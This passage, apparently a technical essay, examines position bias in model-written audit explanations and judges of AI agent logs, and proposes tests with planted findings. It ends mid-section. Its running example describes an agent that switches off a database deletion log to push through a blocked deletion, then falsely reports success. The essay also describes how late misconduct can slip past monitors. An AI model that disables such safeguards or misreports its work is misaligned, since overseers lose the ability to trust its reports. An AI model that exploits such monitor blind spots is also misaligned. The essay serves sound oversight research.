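# Position Bias in Model-Written Audit Explanations and the Verdicts Based on Them

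## Audits that reach a verdict through a written explanation

An AI audit examines what an AI system did on one occasion, or what it tends to do across many. The evidence is mostly text, usually more than anyone has time to read. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) can produce a log of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in a single job. Auditors therefore often have another model read the log and write an account of what happened. A person or a further model then decides from that account whether the agent behaved acceptably.

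The record is the material being audited, which may be a transcript, a set of files or a log. The explainer is the model that reads the record and writes the audit explanation, an account of what it found and what that shows. The judge is the model or person who reads the explanation and gives a verdict, with or without access to the record.

If the explainer draws too much on the beginning of the record, or the judge gives too much weight to the beginning of the explanation, the audit can miss an important event just because it appears late in that text.

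### One audit from record to verdict

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the record of the job has 60 numbered steps. In steps 1 to 8 the agent reads the request, makes a backup and asks permission before it opens a table of payment details. In steps 9 to 51 it does routine merging in small batches, with a check after each. At step 52 a large deletion fails because the database requires every deleted entry to be logged. At step 53 the agent switches the log off. It then makes the deletion, switches the log back on, and at step 60 tells the company that the job went without problems.

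A finding is one fact that bears on the verdict. The most important finding here is at step 53. Its source position, meaning its place in the record, is about 88% of the way through, counting by steps. Counting by tokens might give a different figure, because a step can be as short as a single command or as long as a large file.

Now the explainer writes four sentences: "The agent backed up the data and asked permission before opening payment details. It merged duplicates in small batches and checked each one. It switched off the deletion log to complete a large deletion. It then reported that the job was finished." A finding's explanation position is its place in the explanation, and here the finding about the deletion log is third of four. The judge reads two reassuring sentences before that finding and passes the agent.

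That verdict could be a fair reading of a mixed case, or the first two sentences could have decided it. A tester can find out by moving the awkward sentence to the front, without rewording it, and running the judge again. A decision flip is a change of verdict when only the position or form of the evidence has changed. Judges also sometimes change their verdicts when they reread an identical text, so the tester has to compare the rate of flips with the rate of these changes, called the noise floor.

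The explainer could also have left step 53 out. Every remaining sentence would still be true, and the explanation would pass any check of its faithfulness, meaning whether the record supports what the explanation contains. But its coverage, the share of the record's findings that appear in the explanation, would be lower. To test for such omissions, the tester needs to know in advance what the explainer should have found. The tester can use a planted finding, which is a known fact or flaw inserted at a chosen point in the record.

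### What the judge reads in working systems

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. It has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher supplies a short scenario. An auditor model plays it out with a target model over many turns, inventing the user's messages and the results of the target's tool calls, and a judge model then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge receives the complete transcript with every message numbered. It gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, such as sycophancy, with a written justification that cites message numbers.

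Petri's judge has the record and acts as both explainer and judge. Besides its scores, it writes a summary and a set of highlights, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* says a reader should be able to follow the audit from the highlights without opening the transcript. When people rely on the highlights alone, the two roles are separate again, because the highlights serve as the audit explanation and these readers will not see a late message that the judge did not highlight. The older documentation, Safety Research's *Scorer*, describes much the same outputs, with quoted passages as citations. Neither document gives the order in which the judge produces highlights and scores. The order could matter because a judge that picks highlights first may carry their omissions into its scores.

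In Petri, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The judge then reads a flattened timeline with the branch points marked, so an event near the end of that text may have come early in its own branch.

Late events are fairly common in these records, and sometimes deliberate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised its scenarios so that target models would less often recognise a test, partly by making the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moving them later in the conversation. Several targets then scored lower on unprompted initiative, meaning surprising actions that nobody had asked for. The developers read the transcripts and concluded that some targets had missed or ignored the less prominent opportunities. That is a likely explanation, but the scores would also have fallen if the judge had overlooked late misconduct, and it is impossible to tell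 from the scores alone which happened.

In another Anthropic system, more steps separate the verdict from the original record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language. In a second pass, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and writes a usage summary that analyzes potential harms and cites representative interactions.

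The system can assign a harm class at the first level, where the model reads the interaction itself, or at the second, where it reads only summaries. The order of those summaries gives each one a new source position. Human reviewers read the usage summary first, and they open the cited interactions, plus a random sample, only if they agree that the summary points to a possible violation.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team checked the first-level summaries against the originals and rated 96% accurate enough for deciding about harm and 98% complete enough. These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. However, a summary could pass despite minor gaps, and the figures do not separate gaps early in an interaction from gaps late in it. The second-level check could also miss omissions. Sumers and colleagues scored the harm classes against the reviewers' judgments,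 but the reviewers opened originals only after a worrying summary. An interaction whose summary left out a harmful event could therefore count as correctly classified as harmless.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as constant flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and measured how often an investigator agent could identify the behaviour. The agent questions the target until it has generated 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to ten predictions. Without reading the investigation, a classifier compares the predictions with the true answer and counts a success if any of the ten captures it. Because one match is enough, the order of the predictions should not matter, though this would be easy to test.

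The same chain includes a second, earlier explanation. In one set-up, the investigator could also consult Petri's results on the target, either as summaries of the 50 transcripts with the highest scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour or as the full transcripts. The investigator's success rate was 30.9% in this set-up, compared with 35.5% for the agent without Petri. In runs where it read the summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often.

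One of the hidden behaviours, Increasing Pep, makes the model drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, so the evidence for it lies in the contrast between early and late messages. Petri's summaries explicitly described this escalation, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues were comparing tools and did not vary the order of the evidence, so this result does not measure position bias. It does show that readers can reach the wrong verdict even when the explanation includes the relevant evidence.

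How much a judge loses without the record depends on what the written account omits. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares judges that read all of an agent's steps with judges that read only its final reply, using pairs of runs in which one run is a flawed copy of the other. Some of the flaws leave the reply unchanged. A judge that read the steps and was instructed to check each one distinguished every such copy from its original. A judge with the same instructions but only the reply received identical prompts for the two runs in each of these pairs, and its verdicts differed on 1 pair in 200. An audit explanation normally contains more than an agent's final reply, but a judge that reads only the explanation likewise cannot see any finding it omits.

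The same experiments give an idea of how high a noise floor can be. When the experimenters reran their reply-only judge in October on the runs it had judged in August, it repeated its decision on 289 of 400. More than a quarter of the verdicts changed while the text under judgment stayed the same. (Two months had passed, so drift in the model or its serving software may account for part of that.)

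Such omissions happen in practice. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through graphical interfaces, first extracts evidence as text and then judges it in later steps. In one of its error cases, the first step left out the visual details of a photograph, so the later steps could not check them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues more generally that a judge confined to the supplied text cannot produce decisive evidence that the text lacks, and has to fall back on its prior assumptions. It proposes using a judge that gathers evidence itself.

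Even when the extraction looks sensible, it may make the verdict worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), two model judges compared answers from three datasets, with 500 comparisons from each. When the judges had only a frozen record of extracted evidence to base their verdicts on, they agreed less with human preferences and were less consistent when the answers swapped positions. Asking for the evidence and the verdict in a single call did not have this effect. The cause is uncertain because the frozen procedure also added a call and removed the source, among other changes. The study also judged verdicts against human preferences, which are less clear-cut than whether an agent switched off a log. Still, the result favours letting the judge see the source when it gives its verdict.

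### Position bias and its shapes

Position bias is a change in whether something is selected, or how much weight it gets, caused by where it appears when its content stays the same. An explanation can appropriately draw four fifths of its material from the first third of the record if the agent did nearly everything of note there. That proportion is evidence of bias only if the same finding is less likely to be included when it is moved later in the record.

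An event's position in the source can affect whether the explainer mentions it, while its position in the explanation can affect how much weight the judge gives it. A test has to vary the two separately because they tend to move together in ordinary use. An explainer that recounts events in order will put a late event late in its explanation, so the explainer may omit the event, and the judge may underweight it if it is included. Both differ from candidate order, which is the order in which a judge receives rival answers to compare. Changing candidate order moves whole answers and leaves the order within each one unchanged. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that candidate order flipped between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge.

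Psychologists who study memory for lists have long called extra weight on the first items primacy and extra weight on the last items recency. When both are present, a graph of performance against position is U-shaped. Researchers on language models call this pattern "lost in the middle". MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed the correct answer at different positions in a text and asked models to retrieve it. The models did best when the answer was at the beginning, got worse as it approached the middle, and improved slightly near the end.

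Pure primacy would make step 60 of the invented record the easiest for an auditor to miss, whereas a U shape would partly protect steps 53 and 60 and put the greatest risk around step 30. With a U shape, a test that uses only an early and a late position could find a small difference and overlook the middle of the record, where the risk is greatest.

Lead bias is position bias in favour of the opening of a text. The name comes from journalism, where writers put the main facts in the first sentences, called the lead, and then add detail in decreasing order of importance, partly so that an editor can cut a story from the bottom. Much of the early work on automatic summarization used news because newspapers offered many articles with ready-made summaries. Copying the first three sentences of an article, a method known as lead-3, proved hard to beat. In 2017 Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher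 Manning reported in *Get To The Point* that lead-3 scored slightly higher than their own neural summarizer on the usual measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Their model also scored higher when they gave it only the first 400 tokens of each article instead of the first 800.

News articles put the most important information first, so it made sense for a summarizer trained on them to learn to ignore the end. An agent's transcript usually opens with instructions and plans, and problems can appear only after the agent has done some work. An explainer that treats a transcript like a news article will therefore focus most on the opening, where the least has happened.

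### Why a language model may favour early text

Training data is one possible source of the habit, and the models' architecture may be another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's representation by drawing on those of other tokens, in proportions that the model computes. Most text-generating models also apply a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when many such layers are stacked.

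A three-token example shows the effect. Each token divides its attention evenly among itself and all the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer it draws on the same three positions, but the second token is now half made up of the first. The first token's share of the third therefore rises to about 61%, while the second token's is 28% and the third's own is 11%. After another layer, the shares are roughly 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows because it reaches the third token both directly and through the second, even though no token gives it extra weight.

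Wu and colleagues prove a general version for attention that the model computes from content, under the assumption that certain weights stay bounded. The share of the token in place j, for every j after the first, is at most

C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where t is the depth and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, with ε small enough to keep the bracket positive. As t grows the expression shrinks towards zero, and faster for larger j. In the limit the first token has the whole share, whatever the text is about. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this down without stopping it.

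*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact curve for how influence varies with position when attention is even. With one layer, influence is the same everywhere. With two layers, it is ln(1/x), where x runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. That is about 4.6 one hundredth of the way in, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at nine tenths. More layers make the curve even steeper near the start.

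Real models contain components that counteract the bias toward early tokens. Positional encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, can strengthen the links between neighbouring tokens and so favour recent text within each layer. Wu and colleagues find that this only partly offsets the bias toward early tokens. Their analysis omits residual connections, which carry each token's representation past a layer and add it back in. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them and finds broad, often U-shaped profiles that are much closer to what retrieval experiments report. In this account, the first token does not inevitably take over completely, even at infinite depth. Whether it does depends on how much the layers mix in total.

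These results make primacy and neglect of the middle plausible in an explainer, but they do not predict how large either effect will be. They describe how influence flows in simplified networks, and training can strengthen or weaken a built-in tendency. In audits, the explainer's prompt also usually begins with the auditor's instructions, and the record comes later. The instructions therefore get part of the advantage of coming first, and experiments are needed to measure how much advantage step 1 still has over step 53.

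### The missing experiment

Searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no study that varies where a finding appears in a record and counts how often the audit explanation includes it. They also found none that varies where a finding appears in the explanation and checks whether the verdict changes. The available evidence comes from related work on summarization, model judges and the reports that agents write about themselves. A bias found in news summaries may be weaker or stronger in explanations of an agent's log, where the explainer is told to look for problems.

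The most closely related study is *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026). It keeps the agent's run, the outcome, the correct answer, the judging model and the criterion fixed, and changes only how the evidence from the run is presented to the judge. It then checks whether a verdict that was right with the original view stays right with a more abstract one, and whether restoring the missing evidence corrects the failures. The study varies how much of the evidence the judge can see, but does not test what happens when the judge sees all of it and the damaging part comes last.

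## Measuring which parts of the record an explanation covers

An auditor can check existing explanations for position bias by tracing each sentence to the part of the record it came from. Researchers have done this for several years with summaries of news, scientific papers and meetings. The procedure is fairly easy to apply to audits, but the findings carry over less well, partly because two tracing methods have produced opposite results for the same kinds of summary.

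### Drawing a coverage curve

The tester divides the record, usually into ten or twenty segments of equal length, so that records of different lengths fit on one graph. The tester then matches each sentence of the explanation to its source in the record and counts the matches in each segment.

These counts give the share of the explanation that comes from each segment. To measure coverage, the tester also needs a list of the findings in each segment. If an explanation has one sentence about each tenth of a record, and each sentence reports one finding, the shares are equal. But if the last tenth contains five findings and every other tenth contains one, coverage is 20% in the last tenth and 100% everywhere else.

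A sentence in an audit explanation can also have more than one source. In the invented database job, the sentence about merging duplicates in small batches is based on 43 steps. A method that picks a single best match will choose one of them almost at random, so it is better to spread the match across all the segments the sentence describes.

A very lopsided curve doesn't prove bias, because the findings may lie mostly at one end of the record. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, account for this by defining a summary as position-biased only if it draws heavily on parts of the text that human-written summaries of the same text do not use. They matched sentences with a word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight, cut each article into ten segments, and compared the model's curve with the curve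 for the human summaries.

They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of material that would have to move to turn one curve into the other, multiplied by how far it would have to move. If people draw 25% of their summaries from each quarter of a text, and a model draws 55% from the first quarter and 15% from each of the others, then 10% has to move by one quarter, 10% by two and 10% by three, so the distance is 0.6 quarters. A model that drew 55% from the last quarter instead would get the same distance, so the tester also has to look at the curves.

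The models that Chhabra and colleagues tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Dolly v2, are now outdated. Those three mostly drew on each part of the source about as much as human summaries did. However, on XSum, a collection of news articles with summaries of only a sentence or two, the models favoured the opening and the human summaries did not. The researchers suspect that the extreme compression caused this. An audit explanation may compress its source even more, so a test should ask for explanations of the same length as those in the real audit.

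In an audit, a list of findings from someone who has read the whole record can replace the human summary. But people have biases too. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found that ordinary readers of 120 web documents highlighted early sentences and long sentences more often. A method that kept only the first fifth of each document therefore seemed to agree with readers about what mattered. The agreement vanished when the researchers compared each highlighted sentence with unhighlighted sentences of about the same position and length.

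Nakayashiki and Watanabe also tested the controls on artificial data in which highlighting had no effect. Controlling for position alone still produced a false positive in 20% to 36% of the data sets with a built-in position and length bias, against an intended rate of 2.5%. Matching on both position and length reduced this to between 4.5% and 7%. A tester working with existing audits could similarly match findings by seriousness and step length before comparing early ones with late ones. Matching loses data, however, and they had to discard 38% of the highlighted sentences for lack of a suitable partner.

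### Matching methods and their errors

The oldest of the common methods counts shared word pairs. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*. They took every pair of neighbouring words in a summary, found every place the pair occurs in the source, and counted how many of those places fell into each of 20 segments. This takes little compute and needs no model, but it misses anything the summarizer has reworded and counts accidental repeats. In the database job, "deletion log" might occur in the error message at step 52, in the command at step 53 and again when the agent switches the log back on, and all three would count as sources.

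In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) instead scored every summary sentence against every source sentence with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and rates how close they are in meaning. They ranked the scores, found the largest drop, and kept the sentences above it whose scores also exceeded the average by half a standard deviation.

They checked this against 2,000 pairs of documents and summaries in which professional annotators had marked the true source sentences. On XSum, 78% of the sentences the cross-encoder picked were correct, compared with 50% for word-pair matching. On CNN/DailyMail, a news collection with longer summaries, the figures were 78% and 59%. One XSum summary reported that prominent Liberal Democrats had lost three strongholds in the Scottish Highlands. Word-pair matching traced it to a sentence about the party holding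 its head high, while the cross-encoder found a sentence about the party's defeat in Scotland.

The annotators had marked two source sentences in that case and the cross-encoder found one. Its precision was still 100%, because precision doesn't count the sources a method misses. The cross-encoder was also trained on ordinary English sentences, and nobody has validated it on logs full of commands, file paths and error codes. Before using it on an audit, a tester should mark the sources of perhaps a hundred explanation sentences by hand and see how often the cross-encoder agrees. The tester should measure this separately for early and late parts of the record, because a difference in error rate between the two would look like position bias.

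Matching can also go from the record to the explanation. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) did this in *PoSum-Bench* with 2,773 English and French conversations, including meetings and customer service calls, which are closer to an agent's transcript than news is. They turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the summary sentence closest to each conversation sentence. They counted conversation sentences with unusually poor matches as skipped. They then used the positions of the skipped sentences to compute one score for leading bias and one for recency bias, and labeled the summary according to the larger score.

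The metric is weak, although its focus on what is missing is attractive for audits, where omissions are the main worry. The researchers checked it on artificial summaries, each copied from a fixed part of a conversation so that the right label was known. When they copied the last 15% of medium-length English conversations, which averaged about 10,600 tokens, the metric labelled 44.5% of the summaries as leading (favouring the beginning). It labelled summaries copied only from the middle as roughly half leading and half recency (favouring the end), so a mixture of labels does not mean that a model uses the whole conversation.

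The formula may be the cause. It weights each skipped sentence in proportion to *e* raised to its number of words, so a skipped sentence of 30 words outweighs one of 25 by about 148 to 1, and the label depends almost entirely on the position of the longest skipped sentence. The weights already add up to one, but the formula also divides by the number of skipped sentences, so the score shrinks as conversations get longer. Copying the first 35% of a conversation scored 1.55 on short conversations and 0.09 on the longest, although the bias is the same by construction.

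This weakens the evidence for the main result, that bias decreases in longer conversations. Ten small open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families had bias scores between 1.34 and 1.62 on short English conversations and 0.03 on the longest. Sun and colleagues warn against treating the drop as an improvement, because poor coverage of long conversations could hide a bias. The labels are somewhat more reliable for short conversations, where GPT-4o favoured the beginning in 61% of cases and the end in 29%.

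*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) uses a check that takes even less work. It compares the embedding of a whole summary with those of the beginning, middle and end thirds of the source, and counts the summary as biased if it is clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This could serve as a first screen, but the score leaves out the end, where step 53 would be.

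Audits can avoid much of this trouble by asking the explainer to cite step numbers, the way Petri's judge already cites messages. The tester then only has to check whether each cited step supports the sentence that cites it.

### The dispute over lead bias

Ravaut and colleagues used word pairs to trace summaries back to their sources and found a strong lead bias. They tested Flan-UL2, two sizes of Llama 2, XGen 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 on ten collections of texts. Word pairs in the models' summaries came from the first fifth of the source much more often than those in human summaries, though human summaries often favoured the opening too. Some of this bias was inevitable in the long texts, because the models' input limits ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and the later parts of many documents did not fit. But the bias also appeared in the five collections of short texts, which fitted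 completely within those limits.

An analysis that included only text the models had been able to read, and matched whole sentences by shared words, found the most matches in the first and last tenths. The retrieval experiments had found the same U shape.

Rahimi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B favoured the opening of the text less than human writers did. On a scale from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, the sources of the human summaries had an average position of 0.32, while the models' averages were between 0.36 and 0.42. An even spread would give 0.5, so the models still leaned towards the opening.

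Both teams tested GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B on several of the same datasets, so the matching method probably explains much of the disagreement. According to Rahimi and colleagues, matching by word pairs undercounts material from the beginning of a text. That error alone would make a lead bias look smaller, so it could produce the earlier result only if it affected human summaries more than model summaries. This is plausible for XSum, because about 84% of the word pairs in the dataset's summaries do not occur in the article, and summaries from a model that copies more phrases would be easier to match to the source. But this is a guess, and a direct test would need hand-marked sources for both kinds of summary.

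Some of the evidence that models do not neglect the middle of their sources is also weaker than it looks. In Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles on one event, Rahimi and colleagues point out that the median source position was close to 0.5 for most models. A summary drawn half from the beginning and half from the end could have the same median. Their comparison of the full cumulative curves of source position is more convincing. For four of the five models, the curve stayed within 3 percentage points of the human one. For Mistral, the largest gap was about 22 points, and the median was 0.38, compared with 0.54 for the human summaries. Mistral also took 38% of its material from the opening section of scientific papers, while people took 27%.

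All these curves describe which parts of the source text the summaries drew on, so at best they show whether models and people choose from similar places. They cannot show whether a model would have used a passage if it had appeared elsewhere. Agreement with people is also a poor standard for an audit if the people skimmed the end.

To test the effect of position more directly, Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated articles and had the models summarize them in both orders. Order changed how many source sentences the models used from an article in 13 of 15 combinations of model and collection. In 11 of those 13, the models used more sentences from the article when it came second. The changes were small, at most 0.84 of a sentence, while the models typically used two to six. Within each article, the models drew on about the same places in either order.

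This is good evidence against a general lead bias in those models, for whole articles. However, the prompt asked for the key point of each article, so leaving one out would have violated the instruction. An explainer has no list of events it must mention.

### Faithfulness at different positions

An explanation can mention a late event and still get it wrong. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, measured whether this happens more often for some positions than for others. They had to separate such errors from differences in coverage. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each accurately reporting a different one of five documents. If a checker compares the entire summary with the third document, the summary seems only 20% faithful to it, because only one of the five sentences is about that document.

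They solved this by scoring every sentence against every document and keeping only its highest score. This assigns each sentence to the document it fits best, and in the example all five sentences are scored as fully faithful. The scores came from MiniCheck, a small model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. They had also found that the accuracy of checkers that read all the documents at once depended on document order, and checking one document at a time avoids this problem.

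The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two Mixtral models. In four of six collections, summary sentences about the middle documents tended to be less faithful than those about the first or last, although the Mixtral models mainly favoured the beginning. In a fifth collection, where the prompt asked for a synthesis across ten news stories, the plot of faithfulness against document position was closer to a straight line. In the sixth, which had about 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o and a Claude Opus model of that time were less faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them.

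A sentence that the summarizer made up fits no document well, so when the method assigns it to the position with the highest score, that position may be almost random. Documents on the same event also overlap, which makes the assignment less certain. However, the results stayed similar when the researchers assigned the sentences using a separate model trained to align summaries with sources.

In a further test, Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents so that the most important ones came first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. Their conclusion is that summaries become less faithful when important documents stand in the middle. The individual scores are more mixed:

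| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections. In SummHay, the collection with about 100 documents, the beginning was worst, about 4 points below the middle and almost 22 below the end. In an audit, a tester should score each reported finding for both presence and accuracy at every position. This matters more than whether to expect an I-shaped or U-shaped pattern.

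### Moving the same material

Experiments that move material without changing it come closest to separating position from importance. In an early version, Ravaut and colleagues put one relevant document in each of five or seven positions in turn, filled the others with unrelated documents, labelled which was which, and asked for a summary of the relevant one only. Scores dropped when the relevant document was neither first nor last. Flan-UL2 did best when it was last, XGen and Mistral when it was first, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did well in both cases. GPT-3.5's summaries were equally coherent wherever the document was but less informative when it was in the middle, so a reader could not have noticed the problem from the quality of the writing.

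Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supportive of abortion rights, one opposed and one neutral, all of similar length. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders, and Ma measured how similar each overview was to each article.

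Overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings. The first article's advantage was between 0.02 and 0.04 points, and second and third place did not detectably differ. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposed ones. It had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared word sequences and one of factual support.

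That is a small but consistent advantage for the first position. It is hard to tell how many facts a difference of 0.03 represents, or whether any important fact was left out. The analysis also treated the scores as independent, although each article supplied six. Comparing each article only with itself would have been more sensitive, so the two null results are not strong evidence that order made no difference there.

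Evidence from 2026 is mixed too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested nine models on sets of two to four short videos, rotating the order so that every video appeared once in every slot. It measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered. One of its scores compares early with late slots, and another subtracts the average coverage at the two edges from the average in the middle. A model can score almost zero on the early-late comparison and still cover the middle less than the edges. This happened with InternVL3.5 14B on one set of videos, where coverage was 2.65 points lower in the middle than at the edges.

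For the strongest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference between middle and edge positions was never more than about two points in either direction. With two videos, GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first in one category, but with four videos from the same category it slightly favoured later ones. Results from two positions therefore don't reliably predict results from more. The prompt asked for a separate summary of every video, so these models had little opportunity to leave one out entirely.

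Other recent results are mixed. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal effects of input position on political balance and related qualities in news summaries by Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. *Lost at the End* (2026) varied the position of the one useful passage among up to ten and found that three small vision-language models answered questions much better when it came first than when it came in the middle or at the end, where they did about equally badly. An audit with a planted finding resembles this task in one way, since a single step decides whether the explanation is adequate, just as a single passage decides the result in question answering.

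Lead bias varies with the model, the material and the task, so the combined evidence does not support assuming that a current explainer has a fixed lead bias or that it has none. Testers have to measure it on the explainer and the kind of record they use.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has reviewers list the findings in a batch of real audit records. The reviewers find 100 in the opening thirds of the records and 40 in the final thirds. The explanations include 78 of the early findings and 24 of the late ones, so coverage is 78% for early findings and 60% for late ones.

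This 18-point gap could arise without any position bias. An explainer might include 90% of serious findings and 50% of minor ones, regardless of position. If 70 of the 100 early findings are serious, it includes 63 of those and 15 of the 30 minor ones, for a total of 78, or 78%. If only 10 of the 40 late findings are serious, it includes 9 of those and 15 of the 30 minor ones, for a total of 24, or 60%.

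To find out whether position matters, the tester takes 40 records of database jobs like the one described earlier and makes three versions of each. The versions contain the same steps and differ only in whether the agent switches off the deletion log at step 10, 31 or 53. The explainer writes five explanations of each version, because its output varies even when the record does not. This gives 200 explanations for each position.

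| Agent switches off the log at | Explanations that report it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 184 of 200 | 92% |
| Step 31 | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Step 53 | 164 of 200 | 82% |

Coverage is 10 points lower when the finding appears late in the record than when it appears early, and 17 points lower when it appears in the middle. Coverage in the middle is 12 points below the average of the two ends. The finding is equally serious in every version, so its importance cannot explain these differences.

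The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the 40 records, because five explanations of one record are not independent. If the difference between step 10 and step 53 averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 25 points across records, the standard error is 25 divided by the square root of 40, or about 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 18. The late position would then seem to be worse, but the size of the effect would remain uncertain.

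This design also removes most of the matching problem, because the tester knows what to look for and only has to check whether each explanation reports that the agent switched off the deletion log. The tester should use more than two grades, since a model can mention an event so vaguely that a judge would overlook it. Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 covered the second of two videos badly, it often described the scene in general terms, for example mentioning a pit stop but not that anyone changed the tyres. If 4 of the 184 early reports and 30 of the 164 late ones say only that the agent "adjusted database settings", the rate of clear reports falls to 90% for early and 67% for late, and the gap grows from 10 points to 23.

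Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same, including the headings around the record. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of how Gemma 4 handles two conflicting documents, found that the effect of position varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and how much text the documents shared. A result from one template may not hold for another, so the tester should repeat the experiment when the audit prompt changes.

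### When a move breaks the chronology

Summarization researchers mostly reorder whole documents, because the order of separate news stories rarely matters. Ravaut and colleagues avoided shuffling text within single documents because they feared it would make them incoherent. An audit record is a single document, and its steps often depend on one another.

Step 53 makes sense because of step 52, where the database rejects a large deletion. If the tester moves only step 53 to the beginning, the agent appears to switch off a log for no reason. The explainer might report this step because it is odd, or ignore it because it seems to lead nowhere. Either way, the test would no longer measure position alone.

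The tester can instead move the complete episode, steps 52 to 55 in the original record, which consists of the refused deletion, the switching off, the deletion and the switching back on. The 43 merging steps before it are routine and largely independent, so the episode can come before, halfway through or after them. It then starts at step 9, 30 or 52, and the decisive act, the switching off, falls at step 10, 31 or 53. The episode cannot start before step 9 because the agent has to read the request and make the backup first.

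Timestamps, step numbers and running totals need to match the new order. For example, if a log entry at step 20 gives the number of remaining duplicates, that number must be updated. If the agent mentions the deletion again at step 58, the explainer gets a second chance to notice it. If that mention is only possible in some versions, the tester should remove it from all of them.

When the steps depend on each other too much to rearrange, the tester can pad the record instead. The tester keeps the real events in order and adds, say, 40 routine steps, placing all of them after the episode in one version, half before and half after in another, and all before it in a third. These versions have the same length and content and differ only in the position of the episode. The padding must be believable for that kind of job, and the added length may have an effect of its own.

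Some events cannot be moved. An agent cannot break a rule before anyone has given it the rule, and a false final report has to come at the end. Moving an event can also change how bad it is. For example, opening payment details is misconduct before asking permission but may be acceptable afterwards. Testers can check for this by showing each version of the episode, with the steps around it, to reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test and asking them how serious it is. If the ratings differ between versions, the tester has changed the finding as well as its position.

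## Finding out why a late event is missing from an explanation

In the worked example, the explainer reported that the deletion log had been switched off in 92% of explanations when the event was at step 10 and 82% when it was at step 53. The tester knows from this that coverage falls when the event comes later, but not why. The explainer may never have read step 53. It may also have read the step but lost the information before writing, judged the event too minor to include, or withheld it.

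Position bias explains only some omissions of late events. An explainer that rates an event as trivial, or deliberately conceals it, may well leave it out even if it happens as early as step 10. If the explainer never opened the end of the record, position did cause the omission, but telling it to give late events more weight would not help.

To narrow down the cause, the tester can start with the easiest check, which is searching the tool log for the text. The tester can then ask the explainer about the event, show it the segment alone, and finally move the event earlier and repeat the run.

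### Looking for the text in the tool log

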